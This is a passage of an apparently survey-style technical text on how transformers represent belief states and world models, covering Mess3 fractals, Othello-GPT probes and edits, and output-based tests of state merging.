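The standard description of such a process is a hidden Markov model, which has a set of hidden states. At each step, the model emits a symbol and moves to a state, possibly the same one. Each symbol $x$ has a matrix $T^{(x)}$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the model, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of a process that produces strings of the form 01R01R…, where each R is a fair coin flip between 0 and 1. The process has three hidden states: about to emit 0, about to emit 1, and about to flip the coin. Someone who starts reading at a random point gives each state a probability of 1/3 before seeing any symbols.

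Suppose the first symbol is a 1. The second state always emits a 1, so it contributes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The flipping state emits a 1 half the time, so it contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The first state never emits a 1 and contributes nothing. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives a probability of 2/3 that the symbol came from the second state and 1/3 that it came from the flipping state. The process has since moved to its next state, so the reader now believes it is in the flipping state with probability 2/3 and in the first state, which always emits a 0, with probability 1/3.

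This probability distribution over the hidden states is the reader's belief state. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the belief after reading $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of seeing $x$. If the second symbol is also a 1, only the flipping state can have produced it, and the reader knows from then on where the process is. This process has seven belief states in all, three of them certain.

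Some of the seven belief states give the same probabilities for the next symbol. A 0 and a 1 are equally likely to come next before any symbols are read, after 10, and after 01. But the probability that the symbol after that is a 0 is 1/2 before any symbols are read, 1/4 after 10, and 1 after 01. These histories are therefore next-token-equivalent but not future-equivalent.

### Causal states

Causal states are the Myhill–Nerode classes of a random process. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give every continuation the same probability. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) explains that the current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state, as in an automaton. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) adds that any other summary sufficient for predicting the future refines the causal states, meaning that it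 may split one causal state into several but never mixes two. This corresponds to Goguen's result that every correct reachable machine maps onto the minimal one.

Belief states can be finer than causal states. If a hidden Markov model contains two hidden states that behave identically, two beliefs that divide probability differently between those states predict the same future. In the 01R process, no two beliefs predict the same future, so the seven beliefs are seven causal states.

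A process with few hidden states can still have infinitely many causal states. The Mess3 process, which most of the experiments use, is an example. It has three hidden states, each with its own letter (A, B or C). At each step the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 and changes to each of the others with probability 0.05. The resulting state then emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

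If the reader starts with equal probabilities for the three states, seeing an A changes the belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B follows, the reader first allows for a possible change of state, which gives (0.773, 0.114, 0.114). The reader then multiplies each probability by the chance that its state emits a B and divides by the total, which gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

If every letter is an A, the probability of the first state rises from 0.85 to 0.975, then 0.988, then 0.989, and keeps rising towards a limit just above 0.989 without reaching it. Each run length therefore produces a new belief, and each belief gives different predictions. An exact predictor needs infinitely many states, even though three states can generate the process.

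Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. Reading a letter squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller region nearer one corner. Because this repeats at every step, the possible beliefs form a fractal that contains distorted copies of itself.

### Finding the fractal in a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter in Mess3 sequences of length 10. Its residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to, had 64 entries. For every possible input, they calculated the correct belief $b$ and recorded the vector $a$ in the final layer. They used linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and offset $c$ for which $Wa + c$ came closest to $b$. When they plotted the values of $Wa + c$, the fractal appeared in clear detail.

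A regression with 64 input variables might produce a striking picture from almost any data, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal was blurred early in training and sharpened as the prediction loss fell. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs, so that each vector was paired with the belief for some other input, the regression mapped every vector to the centre of the triangle.

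### Would any good predictor do this?

In a forum thread on the result, one commenter argued that any system that tracks the hidden state by Bayes' rule will contain the fractal, so finding it in an accurate predictor is not very surprising. Another noted that in Mess3 the beliefs and the next-letter probabilities determine each other through a linear formula. For example, the chance that the next letter is an A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of the first hidden state. So a linear probe for beliefs is equivalent to a linear probe for next-letter probabilities, which the network has to produce anyway.

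The second objection is correct for Mess3, where the experiment can't show that the network represents anything beyond the next letter. Shai and colleagues answer it with a second process, which generates bits in groups of three. The first two bits are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Once a reader knows where each group begins, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first one was. But the first bit determines whether the next two bits are equal (after a 0) or different (after a 1). The process has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol probabilities.

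A transformer trained on this process represented such beliefs separately. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between beliefs read from the network with the distances between the true beliefs and found a close match, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). Distances between the next-symbol probabilities matched much less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.31.

No single layer, including the final one, carried these distinctions clearly. The regression recovered the full set of beliefs only when it used the vectors from all the layers together. As in the five-position walk, the final layer only has to support the next prediction. However, combining the layers gives the regression several times as many inputs, which makes a good fit easier. The held-out and shuffled controls described above were also for Mess3. The result is good evidence that the network represents more than next-symbol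 probabilities, but weaker evidence about where or how cleanly it does so.

The authors answer the more general objection by arguing that a transformer can be accurate without representing beliefs linearly. An earlier hand-built transformer solves the second process perfectly without a linear representation. It is therefore an empirical finding that training produces one.

Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026), in *Generative Sequence Modeling for Infinite Memory Processes via Predictive States*, prove a general form of a theorem that applies to recurrent networks. If a state depends only on its previous value and the newest symbol, and always gives the best possible prediction of the next symbol, then it is sufficient for predicting the entire future. No single vector in an ordinary transformer meets the first condition, so Shai and colleagues only hypothesize that a transformer's layers at each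 position, taken together, must contain everything relevant to the future.

### How attention approximates an update

Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, while an attention layer adds up contributions from all earlier positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how one-layer transformers handle this mismatch on variants of Mess3. They found that the activations between the attention layer and the feedforward network form a different fractal from the one that correct beliefs form.

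They could predict its shape by assuming that the network starts from equal probabilities and adds a separate correction for each symbol, as if that symbol were the only one it had seen. If the hidden state changes to each of the other states with probability $x$, the correction for a symbol $n$ steps back is multiplied by $(1-3x)^n$. The attention weights in the trained networks decayed at almost exactly this rate.

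For example, let $x$ be 0.15 and let each state emit its own letter with probability 0.6. An A changes the belief from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), a correction of (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). If a B follows, the correction for the A shrinks to 55% of that, and adding the correction for the B gives an approximate belief of (0.347, 0.527, 0.127). The exact belief is (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). The feedforward network then brings the approximation close to the exact belief.

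The formula also predicts that a single attention head will fail when $x$ is above 1/3. The factor $1-3x$ is then negative, so a symbol's influence changes sign with every step, but attention weights can't be negative. Transformers with one head per layer learned an incomplete version of the belief geometry. With two heads, one can supply the positive contributions and the other the negative ones, and these transformers succeeded. Like the shortcuts for automata, this method computes a belief without updating the previous one.

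The network's final beliefs may also stay slightly wrong no matter how long it trains. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, repeated the original Mess3 experiment with 16 transformers and ten times as many training steps, and the error of the linear map kept falling. In a single run 100 times as long as the original, the error reached a minimum at about 50 million steps, then rose and began to level off. A finite transformer cannot compute the exact beliefs, so Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network may be settling on a nearby representation that it can compute.

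### Beliefs in language models, and edits to them

All these networks were trained on the process being studied. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead tested six existing open language models on prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Most of these processes were new, so the language models had to infer them from the prompt. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with $R^2$ values between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

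Balcells and colleagues then checked whether next-letter probabilities could explain this. For two of their four families of processes, probes on the models' vectors recovered the beliefs better than linear maps from the true next-letter probabilities or their logarithms. The results were mixed for a third family. They found no difference for the fourth, Mess3, as the theory predicts.

High probe accuracy should be interpreted cautiously here. Probes also did surprisingly well on vectors from simpler sequences, in which each letter depended at most on the one before. The model that Balcells and colleagues examined most closely typically predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last three to five letters, although its intermediate layers contained enough information to do better.

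They also edited the vectors at the last ten positions to encode a different belief, and the predictions shifted to match it. Such an edit usually changes the next-letter probabilities too, so the shift doesn't show that the model uses the rest of the belief. When they changed a belief without changing the next-letter probabilities, they could still detect the change in later layers. It is unresolved whether the change affects predictions further ahead, where the extra distinctions would matter.

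In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues trained a transformer only on the combined output of two hidden processes, each of which reacted to the other's output. The transformer represented its belief about each process in a different part of the residual stream. When they replaced one belief and left the other unchanged, the prediction moved about 98% of the way to the correct one for the new combination, although the method did not work for every pair of processes they tried.

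### Fewer dimensions than a hidden Markov model allows

A belief over three hidden states takes only two numbers, since the probabilities add up to 1. Two numbers are also enough to predict some processes that have no hidden Markov model with finitely many states. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on one such process, the Bloch Walk. It emits four symbols, and a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, can generate it. They also trained networks on the Moon process, which no finite quantum system can generate but which has a three-dimensional description of a more general kind.

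These descriptions are possible because they don't require every entry of the state and the matrices to be a probability, as a hidden Markov model does. A generalized model, which is close to a weighted automaton, can have negative entries as long as the probability it calculates for each string is valid. A neural network's vectors can also have negative entries, so running such a model doesn't require quantum hardware.

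Riechers and colleagues found that linear maps recovered the compact representation from both transformers and recurrent networks. The angles between the recovered states matched the predicted ones with $R^2$ values between 0.99 and 1.00. They matched a conventional model that remembers only the last three symbols much less closely, with $R^2$ values of 0.42 to 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for the Moon process.

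They conclude that networks consistently find the most compact representation available. The comparison supports the narrower claim that the compact representation is present and fits better than one particular alternative, but it doesn't rule out that the networks encode further information in other directions. A network that predicts the Bloch Walk exactly also has to distinguish infinitely many causal states, even when it represents them in two dimensions.

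### What a linear map leaves out

The map that recovers the Mess3 fractal uses two directions of a 64-dimensional space and ignores the other 62. A network could store its entire input history in those 62 directions without changing the recovered fractal, so testing whether its representation is minimal requires examining the whole vector.

One approach is to measure how many directions the vectors vary in. In the final layer of the one-layer transformers that Piotrowski and colleagues trained, the two directions with the most variation accounted for 71% to 98% of the total, depending on the version of Mess3. The remaining variation isn't necessarily redundant, because the output layer needs the logarithms of the next-letter probabilities, which are a curved function of the beliefs. The vectors can lie on a curved sheet that extends into a third or fourth dimension and still has exactly one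 point for each belief.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (*Transformers learn factored representations*, 2026) tested this more sharply by training transformers on five independent processes at once. At each step, the transformer received a single token encoding the outputs of all five. Tracking each process separately takes 2 dimensions per process, or 10 in total, while a general belief about all five together takes 242. After training, 95% of the variation in the residual stream lay in 11 dimensions, although its vectors had 120 entries. Networks with 480-entry vectors gave similar results.

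This is the strongest evidence here that training favours a compact representation. The remaining 5% of the variation could still contain information about the history, since a variable that barely changes the vector can be easy to decode. As in Mess3, each belief gives different next-output probabilities, so the result doesn't show that the networks kept distinctions needed only to predict later outputs.

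The same preference can make a network's representation too coarse. When the researchers replaced some tokens at random, beliefs about the five processes became correlated, so tracking them separately lost useful information. The transformers still began with about 10 dimensions, but with enough noise they later added more and predicted better. By contrast, Van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks first separated the training histories and then merged some of them.

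A more direct test of redundancy is to give the network a variable that stops mattering and see whether it disappears from the network's vectors. In a forum post, one experimenter describes trying this with a small transformer and a random "coin" that affected the process for a while and then became irrelevant. The coin's value could still be decoded long afterwards. Removing the direction that encoded it at that point did not affect the predictions, but removing it while the coin still mattered sharply increased the loss.

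When there was only one outdated coin, narrowing the residual stream did not make the network discard it. With several, narrower networks tended to lose the oldest ones first. The post reports informal experiments on toy models without detailed figures, so it can't establish how common it is for networks to keep outdated information. But the finding is plausible because attention can recover the coin from earlier symbols, so a narrow vector doesn't limit what the network can remember. The experimenter proposes repeating the test with a state space model, which has to carry everything it remembers forward in its state.

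## What board-game probes and edits show about internal state

Finding a variable in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in Othello, a board game in which the list of moves determines the state of the board. They can change one disc in a network's internal record of the board and check whether the predicted moves change to match.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player with no legal move passes.

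In Othello, future legal moves depend only on the current board and whose turn it is, so two move orders that reach the same board with the same player to move are future-equivalent. For example, if Black starts on e4 and d5 and White on d4 and e5, with row 1 at the top, the openings f5 d6 c3 d3 c4 and f5 d6 c4 d3 c3 reach the same position.

### A network trained only on moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the data included no description of discs, colours or the arrangement of the squares. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They also trained a network without any games that began with one particular opening move, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error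 rate was 0.02%, so memorized games can't explain the result.

They then trained probes to predict, from the vector at the latest move, whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of the squares. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on 1.7% at the best layer, compared with 26% when applied to an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues chose a square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white. They adjusted the vector at the latest move by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the new board. Each layer also takes input from the unedited vectors at earlier positions, which can restore the old disc, so they repeated the adjustment after every layer from the fourth to the last. They then compared the altered board's legal moves with the same number of the network's top predictions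 and counted the wrong and missing moves.

The edited network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 cases, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network. On another 1,000 cases, with boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network had never been trained on a game leading to such a board, so it must have been combining the states of individual squares.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

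The linear probes failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained new linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes classified up to 99.6% of the squares correctly.

Labelling discs "mine" or "yours" gives the same information as labelling them black or white, once we know whose turn it is. But a direction that represents "mine" corresponds to black on Black's turn and white on White's. Linear probes for black and white reached about 75% accuracy, roughly what we would expect from a probe that detects empty squares and guesses the colour of the others.

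Nanda and colleagues also made edits simpler by adding the direction for "mine" or "theirs" to the vector at each layer. The model then averaged 0.10 errors on the altered boards. It averaged 0.02 when they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

The result also holds for other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the same games, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time, but the rate rose to 3–6% when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

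Yuan and Søgaard also found that a linear map could closely align the final-layer vectors of different models. They consider this stronger evidence for a board representation than the earlier probes. However, the models had all processed the same moves, so the alignment could partly reflect information they retained about those moves. The alignment shows that the models organize information about the game similarly, but not that any of them represents only the state of the board.

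### Has the network forgotten the move order?

A probe that reads the board gives the same output for both of the five-move openings above, but the network's vectors for them may still differ in directions the probe ignores. High accuracy on every square is good evidence that the network distinguishes different boards, even when they differ only in discs that have no effect on the next move. It doesn't show whether the network has redundant states for the same board.

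Another of Nanda and colleagues' probes suggests that the model's internal state holds more than the current board. They trained the probe to detect which discs the latest move had flipped, and it reached an F1 score of 97% (F1 penalizes both missed and false detections). The current board generally doesn't contain this information, because a player who can make captures in two different parts of the board can often make them in either order and end up with the same position. Nobody scored the probe on pairs of histories that share a board, and it could predict some flips from the board alone, but those predictions probably can't account for a score this high.

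The network also appears to use this information. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" direction for one disc, the predictions moved towards those for a board where the disc had kept its old colour. Measured against that board, the predictions averaged 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the edit. Information about the latest flips is unnecessary once the board is known, but it seems to help the network compute the board.

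The board can contain more information than a minimal state needs. When all the squares are full, no moves remain, so every final position is future-equivalent to every other, whatever the colours of the discs. Shortly before that, many discs can no longer affect any legal move. This may be one reason the board probes became less accurate late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30 onwards, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer of the network than the correct board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. But editing the network's board representation in late positions still changed the predictions as intended, with only 0.11 errors on average, so the network was still using it.

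### A board that is present but unused

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that editing the board state sometimes failed even when a probe could decode it. They trained networks with one to eight layers and edited one layer at a time. Even a network with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read most of the board from it. But changing the board in the network's vectors did not change its predictions as expected.

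In the eight-layer network, edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although the probes were close to their highest accuracy there. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network finishes computing the board state in the middle layers and then uses it to work out its predictions. On this account, the residual stream carries the board state to the final layers, where a probe can find it, but edits there come too late to change the predictions.

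Edit experiments also can't show whether the network uses a disc that matters only several moves later, because they compare the predicted next moves with the legal ones. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, adds that a variable can reach a model's internal state by several routes, and that finding it there does not show which route it took. Identifying the route takes a separate test, in which the experimenter removes one source of information at a time.

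### A board or a collection of local rules?

Some researchers doubt that Othello-GPT contains anything as orderly as an automaton. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on a forum, Lin and colleagues argue that the network works out the board from many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. For example, when B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just moved on A4, the network shifts its record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule is sometimes wrong because it also applies when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, but later layers correct the mistake. Across many games, the network's record of a square moved back and forth from layer to layer, as expected if the network combines many unreliable rules.

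The network also seems to use local rules to work out legal moves from the board. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, such as a particular diagonal of opposing discs with the player's own disc at the end. For about three quarters of these patterns, Lin and colleagues found a single neuron in layers 4 to 6 that detects the pattern with an F1 score above 0.99. In most of the layers with such neurons, removing one lowered the probability of the move its patterns make legal and barely affected other moves. The average drop was about 1.5 percentage points.

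In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a small decision tree for each neuron to predict its activity from the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. The trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They then switched off the neurons whose rules matched one pattern. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of the positions where only a different pattern did. Switching off these neurons therefore affects predictions in the expected places, but most of the network's behaviour stays the same.

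Commenters on the forum report replied that parallel computation always looks like this. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, but it looks like a single algorithm because of its loops. If a machine ran all the checks at once, an observer would see only many separate tests. On this view, the important question is whether a short description could generate all the rules, and the evidence doesn't settle it.

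Another commenter pointed out that, since each layer of a transformer reads only from the layer below, the network can't update the board it computed for the previous move. At each move, it must instead build the board from partly finished information about earlier moves. Rules that are usually right, and whose errors are corrected later, may be close to the best that eight layers can do.

The dispute is about how the network computes the board. A network could use thousands of local rules and still compute exactly the same board for every move order that reaches a given position, but using local rules makes this less likely. Two such orders trigger different rules, so the early layers may hold different provisional boards. If later layers fail to correct the board for one order, the final boards will differ too. Lin and colleagues suggest that such failures could explain why Othello-GPT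 makes occasional illegal predictions, which a simple program would never make.

### Two games in one network

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained eight-layer transformers on pairs of Othello variants that used the same move tokens. In one variant, called NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line flip. Many sequences of moves are legal in both this game and ordinary Othello but lead to different boards. The input doesn't identify the game, so a sufficient summary of such a sequence has to include both boards and the probability of each game.

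The network used largely the same directions for both games. Edits with a probe trained on one game worked almost as well on the other. The directions for a square differed more when its state was more likely to differ between the two games, and by the last layer this likelihood explained 95% of the variation between squares. A linear probe could also recover the alternative board where the two boards differed, though less accurately as the game went on. The network thus distinguished the games mainly where the task required it.

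Chawla and colleagues traced the choice of game to a few components in layers 4 and 5. Before any move had revealed the game, the network split its probability on moves legal in only one of the two games almost evenly, with 48% on those legal in ordinary Othello. Adjusting these components could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1%. The same adjustment to a comparable attention head had no effect.

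In another variant, called DelFlank, players can place discs next to any of their own, and trapped discs disappear. DelFlank allows so many different games that a sequence legal in both it and ordinary Othello almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in ordinary Othello after ten moves. On sequences legal in both, probes recover the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Strictly speaking, the network's representation is too coarse, because it loses distinctions that would matter if the game turned out to be DelFlank, but this barely increases the training loss.

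In a third experiment, the two games had identical rules but one used scrambled tokens. A single rotation turned the directions for one board into those for the other, though the two sets had looked unrelated. When Chawla and colleagues applied a similar rotation to the network's vectors at any layer but the last, the network predicted the scrambled game's moves almost perfectly. The same board allows different next tokens in the two games, so a correct network has to keep the two cases apart rather than merge them in the automaton's sense. This network does so while reusing the same arrangement of squares.

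### Changing the rules while keeping the network fixed

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, tested directly how the rules of a game affect whether its board can be edited. They trained the same eight-layer design on four versions of Othello, using 18 million games for each:

- **Standard:** the ordinary rules, under which a move flips 2.2 discs on average.
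- **Adjacent-flip:** players may place a disc next to any of their own, including diagonally. Trapped discs still flip, but only 0.27 per move on average.
- **Adjacent-noflip:** the same placement rule, but discs never change colour.
- **Standard-noflip:** a new disc must trap opposing discs, as in ordinary Othello, but the trapped discs keep their colour.

All four networks predicted nearly as well as possible, so weak prediction can't explain the differences between them. Brodjian and colleagues edited each network in three ways. *Pseudoinverse injection* changes a vector by the smallest amount needed for a linear probe to decode the target board. *Gradient steering* follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe and repeats the edit at later layers, as Li and colleagues did. The *inverse map* is a small network trained to produce vectors from boards, and its output for the target board replaces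 the whole vector at one layer. This method can therefore succeed even if the probes have not found directions that control the predictions.

Each test flipped one disc after 20 moves, using only cases where the flip changed the legal moves. Let $d_{\text{new}}$ be the distance between the edited prediction and the correct one for the altered board, and $d_{\text{old}}$ its distance from the correct prediction for the original board. Both distances count only squares where the flip changes whether a move is legal. Then

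$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_{\text{old}} - d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}} + d_{\text{new}}}.$$

The index runs from −1, when the prediction still matches the original board, to +1, when it matches the altered one. At +0.8, the prediction is nine times as close to the correct answer for the altered board as to that for the original. Edit Fidelity measures how much the edit reduces the error over all squares, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no improvement. Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if its index is at least 0.4 and its fidelity at least 0.25.

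The table gives the Edit Index, with fidelity in brackets. The decoding scores compare a linear probe with a baseline that always guesses each square's most common state, and a score of 1 means the probe makes no errors.

| Version | Decoding from the move list | Decoding from the network | Pseudoinverse injection | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 (0.70) | +0.83 (0.72) | +0.81 (0.62) |
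| Adjacent-flip | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 (0.17) | −0.06 (0.21) | +0.66 (0.49) |
| Adjacent-noflip | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 (0.19) | −0.96 (−0.01) | −0.03 (0.26) |
| Standard-noflip | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 (0.00) | −0.97 (−0.01) | −0.93 (−0.01) |

The board was easiest to decode in standard-noflip, the version where every edit failed. A probe could read the board perfectly from the move list or even from an untrained network, so decoding it from the trained network shows nothing about what the network learned.

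### Why a perfectly decodable board can resist editing

In standard-noflip, the colour of a disc follows from its square, because every game fills in the same checkerboard in a different order. The four starting discs form a small checkerboard, and each new disc extends it. All the discs along a diagonal have the same colour, so no player can trap anything there. Colours alternate along a row or column, so a player can trap only one disc at a time, and the new disc lands two squares from another of the same colour, as the pattern requires.

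To predict legal moves, the network only needs to know which squares are occupied and whose turn it is. Brodjian and colleagues say the smallest sufficient summary is therefore coarser than the board, because it has no separate entry for colour. An edit that turns a black disc white depends on a distinction the network had no reason to learn.

The failed edits show that the network doesn't treat colour as something that can vary independently. They don't show that its representation is coarser in the sense of merging more histories than a board-tracking program would. Among the boards that real games reach, the occupied squares determine the colours, so dropping colour doesn't merge any two histories with different boards. It only removes combinations that never occur, such as a white disc on a black square.

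In standard Othello, edits worked about equally well on boards that games can and can't reach, so the impossibility of an edited board does not by itself explain the failure. A given square holds a black disc in some Othello training games and a white disc in others, so the network can learn what each colour would mean there, even in a combination that never appeared in training.

Adjacent-noflip is a less extreme case, because the legal moves do depend on colour. But a summary simpler than the board is still enough to determine them. It records only whether each empty square touches a black disc and whether it touches a white one. Once a disc has no empty neighbours, its colour can never affect the legal moves again. A network that keeps this summary need not store each disc's colour separately, although nobody has tested whether the trained network works this way.

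Some edits to the network's state did work, however. When Brodjian and colleagues fitted the inverse map only to positions after 20 moves, its index for single flips rose from −0.03 to +0.86. This map worked less well at even-numbered moves further from move 20 and failed at odd-numbered moves, where the other player is about to move. The original map, fitted to all moves, also worked when they swapped the colours of two discs to produce a board that could occur in a game.

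Brodjian and colleagues measured how well edits work but did not calculate the causal states of these games. Their proposed explanation is that simpler rules allow more summaries that omit some of the board's detail but predict just as well, so the network is less likely to represent the full board.

Another possible explanation is that the network looks up colours from the move list. Without flips, a disc's colour depends only on who placed it, so attention can retrieve it whenever the network needs it. The network might therefore never gather all the colours in one vector, even if they are part of the minimal state. One result on adjacent-noflip supports this explanation. The inverse map's index rose to +0.40 when Brodjian and colleagues wrote the edit both at the current move and at the earlier move that had placed the disc. The two explanations are compatible, because causal states determine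 which distinctions a good predictor must be able to make, while the ease of looking something up affects where a transformer makes them.

### Where the board forms

In standard Othello, the inverse map met the threshold for success only after the fourth layer (index +0.57) and the fifth (+0.81). Brodjian and colleagues also replaced the network's vector with the inverse map's output for the *correct* board, which should change nothing. The predictions stayed accurate only at the same two points.

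They then prevented each position from reading any other in the later layers. Doing this from layer 7 onwards raised the prediction loss by only 0.013 nats per move, and from layer 6 by 0.076. Starting at layer 5 or earlier raised it by at least 0.258. By about the end of layer 5, the network has collected most of the information it uses from earlier moves, and the remaining layers compute the legal moves from the vector at the latest move. Brodjian and colleagues call this point a bottleneck.

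These tests come closer to measuring redundancy than any board probe, because the inverse map predicts the vectors from the board. If the vectors depended only on the board, a good enough map could predict them completely. After layer 5, the map explained 83% of their variation. The other 17% may contain information about the move order, or the map may be too simple to capture how the board determines the vector. Either way, replacing the vector with the map's output discards that 17%, and the next-move predictions stay accurate. So the vector may well be redundant, but the differences between vectors for the same board have little effect on the predicted next move.

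### Moving discs seen through rays

Brodjian and colleagues' other environment, Rayworld, contains two discs that move at constant speed across a flat area. An observer sends out 128 rays, and each frame records the brightness of the nearest disc each ray hits. The full state has eight numbers, which give the position and velocity of both discs. The network receives only the frames and predicts the next one. An edit moves one disc to a new position.

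A linear probe could read most of the state from the network, with an $R^2$ of 0.87, but changing the probe's reading by pseudoinverse injection (index −0.10) or gradient steering (−0.16) did not move the disc in the predicted frame. The inverse map succeeded, with an index of +0.59 and a fidelity of 0.66. If Brodjian and colleagues had used only the probes, they might have concluded that nobody could set this network's state from the disc positions.

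They passed each layer's vectors directly to the output layer to find out what the inverse map was writing. A rough version of the next frame appeared after layer 3, and most of the final picture appeared after layer 5. The inverse map started to work at about the same depth. They conclude that the map writes a partly drawn next frame, and suggest that the network shifts recent frames forward without first computing the discs' two-dimensional positions. Unlike in Othello, no layer formed a bottleneck.

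The edits also didn't last. In a set of 32 cases, the index was +0.61 for the first predicted frame but −0.63 one step later. By then the network was relying on the original frames again, which still showed the disc on its old path. The edit persisted only when Brodjian and colleagues rewrote the earlier frames to match it. So the vector at the latest frame is only part of what the network carries forward, as we would expect if a transformer's state includes its whole cache.

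Brodjian and colleagues then tried to make it useful for the network to represent positions. If the observer always looks from the same place, two histories need separate causal states only if they lead to different views from there. If the next viewpoint could be anywhere, the histories need separate states whenever any possible viewpoint would reveal a difference. They prove that allowing more viewpoints can split causal states but never merge them.

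In the new version, the network read a frame before learning the next viewpoint. When it then predicted the view from there, it could attend only to the vector it had computed for that frame, so that vector had to contain the information needed for any possible viewpoint. With eight rays, the index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for pseudoinverse injection and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient steering. With 128 rays, the two values rose to +0.20 and +0.14 but stayed below the threshold for success.

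When the network could attend to the whole history after receiving the viewpoint, the improvement disappeared, and both indices fell well below their original values. An unpredictable viewpoint is therefore not enough if the network can delay processing the history until it has the viewpoint. But the successful version changed both the viewpoint and how much of the history the network could read. Brodjian and colleagues do not report a network with the same limit on attention and a fixed viewpoint, so some of the improvement may come from forcing all the information through a single vector, regardless of what that vector has to predict.

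## Testing from outputs whether a model merges the right histories

Probes and edits need access to a network's internal vectors, but someone who can see only a model's predictions can still run the Myhill–Nerode test. They give the model two histories, add the same continuation to both, and compare the results.

A sequence model outputs probabilities, so Vafa, Chen and colleagues choose a cutoff $\epsilon$, usually 0.01, to decide which continuations count as accepted. The model accepts a continuation after a history if it assigns every symbol in the continuation a probability above $\epsilon$, conditional on the history and the symbols before it.

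### Almost always legal, with no knowledge of the board

A model that predicts next tokens perfectly has fully recovered the automaton, because a continuation is legal exactly when each of its symbols is legal after the ones before it. But a model that predicts them nearly perfectly has not necessarily come close to recovering the automaton.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues show this with a simplified version of Connect-4, in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and nobody wins. A move is legal unless its column is full, so the state is the number of discs in each column. On a board with 1,000 rows, the task requires about $10^{21}$ states, but a model that gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever has happened so far, has only one. Everything this model predicts is still legal when no column is full, which is the case in $(1000/1001)^7$, or 99.3%, of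 the board's states.

Testing only the next move seldom reveals the problem because most boards allow the same next moves. To distinguish two such boards, a test needs a longer continuation that fills a column on one board but not on the other.

### The boundary between two states

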